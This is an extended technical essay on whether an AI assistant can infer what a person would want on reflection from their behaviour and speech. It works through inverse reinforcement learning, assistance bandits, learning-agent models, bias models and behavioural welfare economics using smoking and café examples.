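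A designer might avoid precise figures by assuming only that a want is at least as common among people who would have it on reflection as among people who wouldn't. This mild assumption is probably true of most wants. Under it, evidence that the man wants to smoke can't make it more likely that he would want to quit on reflection. If the odds start out even, the assistant therefore never has a reason to cancel the order.

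But this assumption rules out the addiction model, which isn't absurd, and cases like addiction are among the main reasons for aiming at θ*. The prior also still matters. A designer who accepts the assumption, with figures of 0.9 and 0.1, but initially thinks that 95 percent of people would quit on reflection, gets a probability of 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045) = 0.68 that the man would quit. That designer's assistant cancels the order, and none of the man's purchases will correct the 95 percent figure.

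### Speech as evidence

All the evidence so far has come from a man buying and smoking cigarettes, but speech is also behavior, and a realistic assistant would learn from it. Nothing the man buys shows how he ranks a future in which machines enslave people, but he can say that it would be terrible. This is a strong reply to the worry that machines can learn only about things within a person's reach. It also makes Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs look more far-fetched, though it doesn't refute them, because a planner that reverses all of a man's preferences before he acts can also reverse them before he speaks.

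A machine can't use speech without assumptions, though. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice among options. To learn from a sentence, a robot needs a model of what else the person could have said and a "grounding", a rule that links each possible sentence to things the robot might do. It can then apply the Boltzmann formula to a choice of sentence just as it would to a choice of drink. For example, standing still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so, so the robot can infer that it should go somewhere else. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the robot's model of the speaker is wrong, it may learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

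Suppose the smoker says, "If I thought about it properly, I'd quit." This is a claim about θ* itself, unlike a wish not to want cigarettes. To use the claim, the machine needs to know how often people say this if they would quit on reflection, and how often they say it if they wouldn't. If those figures are 0.8 and 0.3, the odds that he would quit rise by a factor of 2.67, and a probability of 0.10 becomes 0.23. But many contented smokers would say the same thing to a doctor. If that raises the second figure to 0.6, the probability rises only to 0.13.

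Listening to him can't provide either pair of figures. He makes his prediction with the beliefs and cravings he has today, and repeating it a hundred times shows only that he believes it. To find out how accurate such predictions are, somebody would have to follow people who made them and see what they wanted after reflecting.

### Watching people reflect

Following people in that way would give an estimate of P(θ* | θ_now), which no amount of shopping data could supply. Suppose that 100 people who want to smoke go through a stated procedure, such as a calm year with good information, and 60 of them want to quit at the end. The estimated probability that someone who wants to smoke would want to quit on reflection is then 60%, and that estimate can replace the designer's guess. The proof above doesn't exclude this method, because the evidence comes from people who have reflected.

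The estimate might not apply to the man, because people who volunteer to spend a year thinking about smoking are probably already more inclined to quit than he is. The study would also work only for procedures that real people can complete, which excludes Railton's because it requires complete knowledge and unlimited imagination. The researchers would still have to work out what the participants want at the end. Someone who buys cigarettes after the calm year may have decided to smoke, or may have decided to quit and failed. To tell these apart, the researchers would need a human model, so they would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

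*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes something similar for a single person. It would judge a course of events partly by whether the person endorses it at the end, by the preferences they have then. The paper acknowledges that using this measure requires first specifying how to elicit or infer the endorsement. The later preferences are also just the person's θ_now at a later time, unless the time in between counts as reflection.

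A machine might also learn more by intervening than by watching. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. A biased user misperceives some of the results. Suppose that an option succeeds half the time, and the user correctly recognizes 90 percent of successes but mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 60 percent of the time, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60 percent of the time would behave the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the bias is fixed like this, and the machine sees only the user's choices, the probability it assigns to the user being biased never changes from the prior.

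The paper then lets the machine interfere by making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, but a user with strong enough confirmation bias, who discounts results that contradict what they already believe, keeps choosing it. Under the paper's assumptions, a limited number of forced failures is enough to tell the two apart with as little error as the designer likes. The method can't detect every bias, though. It misses a user who sometimes mistakes successes for failures but never the reverse, because that user sees forced failures correctly, just as an unbiased user does.

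Making the man's cigarettes unpleasant for a month might likewise show how firmly he believes he enjoys them, but that only describes his current state of mind. To learn about θ*, the machine would have to change how much he knows or how long he thinks, for instance by giving him the facts and a calm year to think, and then see what he wants, but by then he would have done the reflecting himself.

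## Does watching people learn what they like solve the problem?

Few people spend a calm year reflecting, but people find out what they like all the time. Someone who moves to a new city tries several cafés, goes back to a few, and after some months has a favorite. An assistant watching them would see how their choices changed and where they settled. A designer could therefore let θ* stand for whatever a person's choices settle on once they have finished learning. Nobody would have to guess how many smokers would quit on reflection, because the machine could wait and see what they ended up choosing.

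Watching people learn what they like is probably the best case for inferring reflective preferences without a detailed model of reflection. Several groups have worked out what a machine can learn from a person who is still learning, and some of their results are encouraging.

### Helping someone who is still finding out

The standard mathematical model of learning by trial is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player has several options, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average, and can find the best one only by trying them. The player's regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

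Chan and colleagues put a robot between the player and the options. The player is now a person, and the reward is how much they enjoy what they get. In each round the person asks for an option, based on everything they have tried so far. The robot delivers that option or a different one, and the person finds out how much they enjoy it. The robot sees what the person asks for and what they get, but never how much they enjoy it. The hidden parameter θ determines how enjoyable each option is, and neither the person nor the robot knows θ at the start.

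If the person knew their tastes from the start, the robot could do well by delivering whatever they had requested most often. A Boltzmann-rational coffee lover with β = 1 asks for coffee 73 percent of the time and tea 27 percent. Chan and colleagues prove a bound that implies a robot using this rule would serve this person fewer than nine wrong drinks on average, even if it worked forever. No such limit exists when the person is still learning their tastes, because even the best strategies for an ordinary bandit keep making occasional mistakes, and the total grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

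The same rule can fail badly when the person is learning. Suppose a man knows that coffee is always worth 0.5 to him. He has never had tea, which would be worth 1 to him seven times in ten and 0 otherwise. He tries it once and after that asks for whatever has been better on average. If that first cup is worth 0, he asks for coffee every day from then on, the robot keeps serving it, and he gets 0.2 less per day on average than he would have gotten from tea.

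A robot designed to account for his learning would occasionally bring him tea even though he wasn't asking for it. After enough cups, his average for tea would approach 0.7, and he would start asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that this works whenever the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. The robot has to keep delivering every option, though less and less often, and otherwise deliver whatever the person has requested most often. The average loss per round then approaches zero.

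They also trained robots for a version in which the robot decides each round whether to choose for the person or let the person choose. Robots trained to help a learner first chose each option equally often, to give the person experience. Then they watched the person choose, and finally picked the option the person seemed to like best. Robots trained to help someone who already knew their tastes skipped the first stage.

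### Why a worse learner can be easier to help

Suppose someone follows a crude rule of asking for the same thing again if they enjoyed it and for something else if they didn't. Given two options that they enjoy 80 percent and 50 percent of the time, they would keep choosing the worse one 29 percent of the time indefinitely, because every disappointment makes them switch.

But from each request, the robot can tell exactly whether the person enjoyed the last delivery. It then has the same information as the person, so it can ignore their requests and follow the best known learning strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that with such a person the pair can do as well as the best possible learner. In their simulations, which had four options and 50 rounds, the pair's regret was 3.5, against 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Help added 3.75 to the crude learner's total reward, but only 0.60 to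 that of a more sophisticated learner, who chose each option with the probability that it was the best.

The robot can help only as much as the person's behavior allows. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information. Chan and colleagues' bound implies that, to be wrong at most 10 percent of the time, the robot must get at least 8 of those bits from what the person does. It gets none of them if the person thinks things over but doesn't act any differently.

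The robot also needs a correct model of the kind of learner it is helping. When robots wrongly assumed that people already knew their own tastes, their help lowered the total reward by 1.97 for the crude learner and by 3.95 for a learner who picked the option that had done best so far nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. A robot trained for the wrong kind of learner could also do harm, although one trained for this last learner helped all the imperfect learners in the study.

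Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a learner can even reveal more about their preferences than someone who already understands the situation. In their simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with some probability the fruits are swapped. If that probability is one half, the choice of action makes no difference, so someone who knows this chooses at random regardless of which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know this tends to repeat an action that produced an apple if they like apples, and to switch if they don't. An observer can therefore infer the learner's taste from how their behavior changes, but not from their first action.

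Giles and Chan then simulated people finding their way around a slippery five-by-five grid. The machine began by giving each of 25 possible reward settings a probability of 4 percent. When the simulated people chose fairly noisily (β = 2), learners could reveal more about their rewards than people who knew the grid, but when they chose more reliably (β = 10) the reverse was true. If the machine mistook a learner for someone who knew the grid, or the other way around, the probability it gave the correct setting was barely above 4 percent after 181 attempts. Smaller errors mattered less. In one case the machine misjudged a parameter of the learning rule by a wide margin and still gave the correct setting a probability of at least 20 percent.

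These results come from simulated learners who follow simple rules. Lawrence Chan, first author of the bandit paper, later reviewed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. He still thinks that people often discover their preferences only by experiencing things, and he considers the paper's main result to be that a robot that ignores this may keep them from learning. But he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and says it is unclear how to build human learning into practical algorithms. He also says the paper would have been much stronger with data from real people.

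### Copying the last choice

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which Russell co-wrote, requires less, because its machine only watches and doesn't need to know the person's learning rule. In each round, the person chooses an option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The machine sees the choice and has to predict the reward function.

The paper first assumes that the person is a no-regret learner. Such a learner can still have regret, but their average regret per round shrinks toward zero. If f(T) is the most total regret they can have after T rounds, then f(T)/T approaches zero. With f(T) = √T, for example, their regret is at most 10 after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round.

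The machine predicts that the person's last choice is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, so an assistant that acts on this prediction repeats the last choice. In each round it loses whatever the person lost in the round before, except in the first round, when it has nothing to copy and loses at most 1. Its total loss is therefore at most 1 + f(T). With f(T) = √T and 10,000 rounds, that is 101, or about 0.01 a round.

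The method also works when the person faces different situations, because the assistant can copy the last choice made in each one. The assistant has nothing to copy the first time each situation comes up, so with 50 situations the bound in the same example rises to 150, or 0.015 a round.

This approach needs no prior over reward functions, no value of β and no account of how the person learns. But the assistant does only as well as the person did a day earlier. Like Christiano's perfect predictor, it repeats people's mistakes and can't help them do better than they do on their own.

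### What settled choices hide

The paper also proves that no method can do much more than this with no-regret learners in general. Suppose a man drinks coffee every day. Coffee might be worth 1 to him and tea 0, or both might be worth 0.5. In either case he has no regret and behaves the same way. Plotted as points, the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart, so any estimate the machine makes must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. If that one is correct, the machine's errors add up to more than 3,500 over 10,000 days.

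This matters when circumstances change. If the shop runs out of coffee, the assistant has to decide whether to make tea or drive to another shop. The right decision depends on how much the man prefers coffee to tea, which his choices never revealed. The assistant also can't reliably work out how often he would choose each drink if he were Boltzmann-rational, because the two reward functions predict different frequencies.

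A person who tries everything first may reveal no more about what they like. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner who picks at random for about T^(2/3) of T rounds, or 464 out of 10,000, and then stays with the option that did best. This is a no-regret learner, but the 464 early picks are random, so they carry no information about what the person enjoyed.

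Guo and colleagues show that a machine can recover the actual rewards if it knows that the person follows one of two families of learning rules. Under these rules, the better an option has been, the longer the person keeps trying it. But what the machine can learn about an option still depends on how often the person tries it. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/16 divided by the square root of the expected number of tries. For 100 expected tries, this lower bound is about 0.006. For an option that the person never tries, it stays at 1/16, however long the machine watches. A good learner soon drops poor options, so the machine learns little about them.

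### Learning from people who keep making mistakes

The machine can learn more from a person who keeps making mistakes. The second half of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* models the person as Boltzmann-rational with a fixed β, choosing according to their current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the true rewards over time, but because β doesn't change, the person never entirely stops choosing worse options.

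The machine counts how often the person chooses each option and infers the rewards from those frequencies. If β is 1 and the person ends up choosing coffee 73 percent of the time and tea 27 percent, the difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27, which is about 1. This method finds only differences, because adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change any choice. The paper therefore assumes the rewards add up to a known total.

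The proof bounds two sources of error. The first is chance variation in the counts, as when estimating a coin's bias from tosses, and it shrinks to a tenth with 100 times as many choices. The second is the early choices, which are misleading because the person's estimates were still wrong. If the total error in those estimates grows like √T, its average effect shrinks at the same rate as the chance error. The machine's average error per round therefore approaches zero.

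The guarantee counts only the rounds after the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak for rarely chosen options. If someone chooses an option 0.1 percent of the time and the machine's count gives 0.15 percent, its estimate of that option's reward is off by about 0.4. The machine also needs the correct value of β. If it used β = 2 in the coffee example, it would infer a reward difference of 0.5.

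Two conjectures remain open. The first is that, when a person repeatedly faces the same choice, some method can predict a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error that grows no faster than β√(A × T), up to a constant, where A is the number of options. The second is that a similar bound holds for people who face changing situations. The paper measures this error by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and proves that predictions accurate in this sense would also lead to good decisions. It does not settle whether its bounds are the best possible or whether the results hold when rewards vary by chance.

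In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to infer what a learner currently believes about the rewards, whether or not those beliefs are true. Their learners choose partly at random and tend to try options they are unsure about. How often they choose an option depends on how much worse they think it is than the alternatives, relative to how uncertain they are. The machine can work out this uncertainty from how often the learner has tried each option, if it knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how much the rewards vary.

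For example, in one version of their model, a learner might choose coffee 84 percent of the time and tea otherwise. If the uncertainty about each drink is 0.5, the learner believes coffee is better by about 1. If the uncertainty has fallen to 0.1, the same choices mean the learner believes coffee is better by only about 0.2. The method fails once the learner almost always chooses coffee, because very different beliefs about tea then produce almost the same choices. In Petriconi and colleagues' simulations, the share of rounds from which the machine could learn anything fell toward zero as the learners settled.

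This is a problem for inferring θ* from a person's settled choices. While people are still learning what they like, their choices reflect beliefs that may be wrong. By the time their beliefs are likely to be right, their choices show which option they like best but little about how much they value the others.

### Four assumptions that suit cafés

To help someone choose a café, an assistant may only need to know their favorite. The person has fairly stable tastes, faces the same choice many times, finds out at once how good the coffee is, and eventually settles on a good café. The theorems depend on all of these conditions, but people usually appeal to reflection when at least one of them fails.

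The woman with two job offers has to choose once. She has made no previous choice for an assistant to copy, and the guarantee would be of little use if she had. The loss over T rounds can't exceed T, so a bound of 1 + √T is uninformative before the third round. If she chose ten jobs over her lifetime, the bound would be about 4.2 out of a possible 10. The machine could watch other people who had taken similar jobs, but it would have to assume how much she resembles them. Her first job might also change what she values, whereas the bandit's rewards stay the same whatever the player tries.

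The smoker has made thousands of choices, but she has never tried an e-cigarette, which she would like better. Suppose that a day of cigarettes is worth 0.5 to her and a day of e-cigarettes 0.7. After 10,000 days, or about 27 years, her regret is 2,000, while a no-regret learner with f(T) = √T would have a regret of at most 100. So she isn't a no-regret learner, even though her choices have been steady. The machine sees only her purchases, so it can't tell whether she settled on cigarettes after trying the alternatives or never tried them.

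Chan and colleagues' robot would help her by bringing her an e-cigarette from time to time. This is an advantage over passive watching, and it needs no theory of what she would want on reflection. But the proof requires the robot to keep delivering every option on its list. That is fine for an option like tea, but nobody would want the robot to do it if the list included heroin or moving abroad.

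Feedback can mislead a person even about things she has tried. For one of the earlier smokers, the risk of an early death outweighs the pleasure of smoking. She gets a little of that pleasure every day for decades, but an early death would come only once, if at all, and she could make no choices after it. If she learns only from how each day feels, she will settle on smoking.

The version of the theory with changing situations could treat a smoker's health as part of the situation. It measures regret by comparing her life with the best one she could have lived from the start, so her early death would count. But by that measure, a smoker who finds out about the damage at sixty has a great deal of regret, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

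Arguments are the hardest case because they can change what people want without giving them any new experience of the options. Another of the earlier smokers quit after a year of thinking, when the value she put on an early death had fallen from −30 to −60. In the models, the reward function is fixed and people learn only from rewards. Her purchases are the same whether the fixed value is −30, which would make quitting a mistake, or −60, which would make all her earlier years of smoking a mistake.

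One advantage of the copying assistant is that it stops ordering cigarettes as soon as she stops asking for them, without having to understand why. But the reason for aiming at θ* was to help her before she reflected, and a copying assistant always waits until afterward. Waiting also doesn't settle what θ* is for the smoker who would quit if she heard one argument first and keep smoking if she heard the other first, because her choices would become stable either way.

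Even if a defender treats listening to an argument as one more option that a person can try, the theorems would apply only if the argument gave her a reward that depends on θ*, as a sip of coffee gives her a reward that depends on her taste. An argument gives her at most a feeling of being convinced, and she would have that feeling whichever argument she heard first.

### "No regret" as a model of reflection

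If the true reward function stands for θ*, then assuming that a person has little regret means assuming that they mostly want what they would want on reflection. In that case, the no-regret assumption is a claim about the model of reflection, P(θ_now | θ*), even though it doesn't mention reflection and leaves open how people learn.

To see how strong the no-regret assumption is, suppose a person loses 1 on each day they act against θ* and nothing on other days. If their regret after 10,000 days is at most √10,000 = 100, they act on their reflective preference on at least 99 percent of those days. The more optimistic of the two designers in the last section assumed only 90 percent. The no-regret assumption also rules out the addiction model, because someone who would quit on reflection but smoked every day would have a regret of 10,000.

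So "no regret" is a model of reflection. It is mathematically weak, because it allows people to learn in any order and by any method. But it is a strong claim about where they end up, and their choices can't confirm it. For coffee and films the claim is easy to believe, because there is little to find out beyond what people enjoy. A designer who applies it to a woman who has smoked every day for 27 years is assuming that she would not quit on reflection.

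## Can models of human error stand in for a model of reflection?

A designer who thinks this woman has been making a mistake for 27 years could try to identify the kind of mistake. Psychologists know much more about human error than about what people want after a calm year of thinking. If reflection mostly removes errors, the designer could describe her errors, work out what she would choose without them, and take the result as her θ*.

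### Planning to quit tomorrow

One common error is to be more impatient when a reward is immediate than when it is far off. Psychologists model this as hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + k × d, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they take the $100 instead.

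A smoker could go wrong in the same way. Suppose each day's cigarettes give her pleasure worth 6 at once and coughing worth −10 the next day. Today's cigarettes are worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 to her, so she smokes. Tomorrow's are worth 6/2 − 10/3 = −0.33, so she plans to quit tomorrow. She makes the same plan every day and breaks it the next. If she didn't discount, a day's smoking would be worth 6 − 10 = −4.

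A contented smoker who doesn't discount the future and values the coughing at only −5 buys the same cigarettes each day as the impatient smoker. An assistant that takes grocery orders a day ahead could still tell them apart, because the impatient smoker leaves cigarettes off tomorrow's list and then goes out to buy some. The assistant could detect her error from this behavior, although she has never reflected on it.

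Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this kind of inference into an algorithm. It considers many possible people, who differ in what they like, what they believe, how impatient they are and how randomly they choose. Some of the impatient ones are naive, meaning they expect to go on weighing their options as they do now, while others are sophisticated and correctly predict that they will give in to temptation. The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to infer all these traits together.

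Their main example has two walkers looking for lunch, Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut store. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to the cafe, but it leads past a donut store and she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer path that avoids the store. Alice's route would be odd for someone who simply wanted a donut, because another branch of the store was closer to where she started.

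Suppose a donut is worth 6, lunch at the cafe is worth 15, and k is 1 for each step of the walk. The nearest donut store is 3 steps away and the cafe is 6, with another donut store on the way to the cafe, after 4 steps. At the start, the nearest donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe 15/7 = 2.14, so Alice sets out for the cafe. When she reaches the donut store on the way, a donut is worth 6 and the cafe, now 2 steps away, is worth 15/3 = 5, so she stops for a donut. Beth foresees that she would stop there too. A detour of 8 steps makes the cafe worth 15/9 = 1.67, which is still more than 1.5, so she takes the detour.

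A machine that knows these distances, k and the value of a donut learns a lot from Alice's lapse. The cafe must be worth more than 10.5 to her, or she would have gone to the nearest donut store, and less than 18, or she would have walked past the second one. If someone with no impatience had walked straight to the cafe, the machine would have learned only that the cafe was worth more than 6.

### Errors that inform and errors that mislead

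A mistake can thus reveal more than a correct choice. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how general this is. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism and short-sightedness, in small decision problems with 64 possible reward settings. For seven of the eight, at some strength of the bias, a machine with a correct model of the bias inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. They used simulated people because nobody can check an inference about a real person's rewards without first assuming how that person errs.

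The machine has to know the bias, though. When it treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. It did better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. Rohin Shah explained the problem with the noise assumption on Filan's AXRP podcast. If someone makes the same mistake every time, a machine using a Boltzmann-rational model has to infer either a very unlikely series of random errors or that the person wanted the result. Such a machine would become more and more certain that the impatient smoker likes smoking on balance.

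### What other people make of Alice

Evans and colleagues checked their algorithm against human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and then either Alice's route or Beth's. They scored four explanations of the route from 1 to 3, and gave the highest scores to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

In another experiment, people saw no earlier walks and didn't know whether the walker had accurate beliefs. They wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. Many thought of false beliefs, suggesting that Alice might not have known about the nearer donut store and that Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The algorithm and the judges agreed on the three most likely explanations in each case, and both rated false beliefs and plain preferences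 above impatience.

The last experiment showed 50 people three walks by the same person, who ended up at the donut store twice and once took the long route to the cafe. Of the 50, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the cafe, and the algorithm gave that preference a probability of 59 percent. A model that leaves out impatience infers that the walker prefers donuts.

The two figures are close, but the evidence is weak. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split, and the usual margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The result is stronger evidence against the rule that people prefer what they choose most often, because nearly all judges who followed that rule would have said donuts.

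The judges' agreement with the algorithm suggests that it infers preferences from behavior much as people do, but both could be wrong about what the walker values. Judges who thought that people ought to want the healthier lunch would have given the same answer. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment.

The algorithm also relies on an assumption that no experiment tested: that Alice's real preferences are the undiscounted ones, which favor the cafe, and the pull of the donuts is a bias. But Alice might remember how much she enjoys donuts only when she smells them, in which case her original plan was the error. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, some planner fits this reading too. A designer who uses the algorithm to find θ* assumes that Alice, on reflection, would endorse her plan to go to the cafe. That assumption is a model of reflection in which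 P(θ_now | θ*) allows only for impatience.

### Learning the errors from data

A designer who lists biases by hand will probably get some of them wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because, as people often do, the student underestimated the work. A machine that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

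Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner, the rule that maps rewards to behavior, with a neural network. The impossibility theorem meant that they needed some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations, and also either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

When some rewards are known, training has two stages. The network first learns to reproduce the person's behavior in the tasks with known rewards, which teaches it the person's biases. The researchers then freeze the network and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until it reproduces the person's behavior there too. When no rewards are known, they first train the network to plan optimally, then train it further to fit the person's behavior. Shah told Filan that when they learned the planner and rewards together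 with neither premise, acting on the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, as a random reward function would.

The learned planner sometimes led to better inferences than a wrong assumption about the person's biases. But the network only approximated planning, and the approximation worsened the inferences much more than learning the biases improved them, even when the machine knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers would need to combine data with what they already know about human bias. The experiments used small simulated grids and neural networks from 2019. Better networks might remove most of the approximation error, but they would still need the assumptions.

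To learn a planner that corrects for reflection, the designer would need tasks in which they already know what the person would want on reflection. Such tasks may be possible. Filan pointed out that an experimenter can pay people in lottery tickets. If people want to win and judge gambles by expected value, two tickets are worth twice as much to them as one. The experimenter then knows the reward and can study people's errors.

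It is doubtful whether the lesson would carry over to cigarettes. Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The smoker may be patient with lottery tickets but impatient with cigarettes, which she craves.

### Correcting a false belief

By Sobel's argument, false beliefs are the errors with the best claim to be corrected. The two women both value the pleasure of smoking at 20. The misinformed one values an early death at −100 but thinks her risk is 10 percent when it is 50. The other knows the risk and values an early death at −30. Full information would therefore make only the first one quit.

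To work this out, the assistant has to know both what each woman believes and what she values. Her purchases show only that her estimate of the risk, multiplied by how much she minds an early death, is less than 20.

Rawat and Rust show that the problem is general. They count 211 unknown numbers behind the behavior of a person who faces 10 situations with 2 possible actions in each. Most of these are beliefs about what each action leads to. The behavior provides only 10 numbers from which to infer all 211.

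One solution is to study people whose rewards are known. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If the players' beliefs also have a fairly simple form, researchers can use the directions of their serves to infer how they think each direction affects their chances of winning. The researchers concluded that the players served less well than they could have because some of these beliefs were wrong.

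Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which they call rational expectations. They can then estimate the beliefs from what happens. If they also know how much a person discounts the future, and the reward for one action in every situation, they can recover all the other rewards. They can also recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching someone in two settings with sufficiently different probabilities.

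But assuming rational expectations would defeat the purpose here. The machine would assume that the misinformed woman knew her risk was 50 percent. Since she smokes anyway, it would infer that she values an early death at no worse than −40, and it would renew her order. Rawat and Rust warn that some recent methods, which learn from recorded outcomes without modelling anyone's beliefs, implicitly make the same assumption.

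The assistant could combine several kinds of choice to recover both her beliefs and her values. Suppose that she would pay up to 20 for cigarettes that she believed were harmless and up to 10 for ordinary ones. The difference of 10 is her estimate of the risk multiplied by how much she minds an early death. Suppose that she would also pay up to 10 for a bet that pays 100 if a smoker much like her dies early. Her estimate of the risk is then 10 percent, so an early death is worth −100 to her. At the true risk of 50 percent, smoking is worth 20 − 50 = −30 to her, and the assistant can tell that she would quit if she knew the facts. The better-informed woman would pay up to 20 for the harmless cigarettes, 5 for ordinary ones and 50 for the bet. An early death is therefore worth −30 to her, and smoking is still worth 5.

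This is a success for error models, because the assistant has predicted one effect of reflection without observing anyone reflect. But its prediction relies on assumptions that could fail. For example, many people think they are luckier than others like them. If the misinformed woman puts the risk at 50 percent for other smokers and 10 percent for herself, the bet reveals her belief about other smokers instead of her belief about herself. The assistant then infers that an early death is worth only −20 to her, values smoking at 20 − 10 = 10, and renews the order. Rawat and Rust say that researchers have done little work on distinguishing people who can't work out the best action from people who have irrational beliefs.

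Even a perfect correction for human error leaves a person's values unchanged, so the assistant would not foresee that the better-informed woman would quit after a year of thinking.

### How wrong the human model can be

All of these corrections need an accurate model of how people's preferences lead to their behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't expect anyone to have a perfect one, because building it would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. It therefore matters how fast errors in the inferred preferences grow as the model becomes less accurate.

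That depends on which part of the model is wrong. In their work on the sensitivity of IRL, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. A wrong value of β adds no distance on this scale, because it makes all the inferred differences too large or too small without changing their order.

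Skalse and Abate prove that if the machine's discount rate differs at all from the person's, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. For example, suppose someone would slightly rather not move house, so that moving is worth −1 to them, and they multiply the value of anything a year away by 0.90. A machine that assumed 0.91 could explain their reluctance by a reward of 909 on moving in and −1,000 a year later, since 909 − 910 = −1. But at the person's real rate, the same rewards come to 909 − 900 = 9, so moving would look attractive.

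The machine also can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the probabilities a person assigns to the outcomes of their actions. This matters for false beliefs, because the machine has to estimate those probabilities.

These are worst cases, which arise because the machine may consider any reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that nearly cancel each other out. The cigarette example is much safer because the assistant has only two values to find. If it put the misinformed woman's estimate of the risk at 11 percent instead of 10, it would value an early death at −91 instead of −100 and smoking at about −25 instead of −30, and it would still cancel the order. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions may help, provided that the true one stays in the set. They are less convinced by the more reassuring result of Hong and colleagues,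 who leave open whether the technical condition it depends on usually holds.

An assistant that only copies people can work with a wrong reward function because it never has to apply that function in circumstances they haven't faced. Correcting people is riskier, because the assistant acts against their choices based on its model of them and is fully exposed to any error in that model.

### What economists do with inconsistent choices

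Economists have a similar problem. They traditionally measure how well off people are by what they choose, but this doesn't work when people choose differently depending on the default or the time of day. Behavioral welfare economics is the field that deals with such cases.

Bernheim and Rangel (2009) take the most cautious approach in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They rank options using only the person's choices, without looking for a true preference behind them. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the circumstances. The impatient smoker turns cigarettes down a day ahead and accepts them on the day, so neither smoking nor quitting counts as better for her. If she always takes the cheaper of two identical packets, the cheaper one counts as better. The designer can get a fuller ranking by setting aside some of her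 choices, such as those she made while misunderstanding what was on offer. This would deal with the woman who was wrong about her risk, but not with the impatient smoker, who understands her options on both days.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has an underlying preference and that some mental process distorts it. The analyst has to specify the process, then look for the preferences that could have produced all of the person's behavior. Suppose the woman who could work in her home town, go abroad or keep her present job ranks the options in that order on Monday. On Wednesday she ranks going abroad first, her present job second and the home town last. If her errors can swap only one pair of neighboring options each day, the only underlying ranking that fits both days is abroad, then home town, then present job,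 which she gave on neither day. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would establish only that going abroad is better than her present job. The rest of the ranking depends on the assumption about how she errs.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study the preferences of whole populations. Suppose that 50 percent of workers join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90 percent when they have to opt out. If defaults only ever move people toward the default option, 50 percent would join either way, 10 percent would stay out either way, and 40 percent would go along with the default. Among workers who choose consistently, five in six want the pension. The choices of the other 40 percent don't show what they want, so the share of all workers who want it could be anything from 50 to 90 percent. To narrow this range, Goldin and Reck need to know how people's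 preferences relate to their sensitivity to the default. Similarly, a designer who wants to learn about smokers in general from those whose minds never change would need to know how smokers' preferences relate to whether their minds change.

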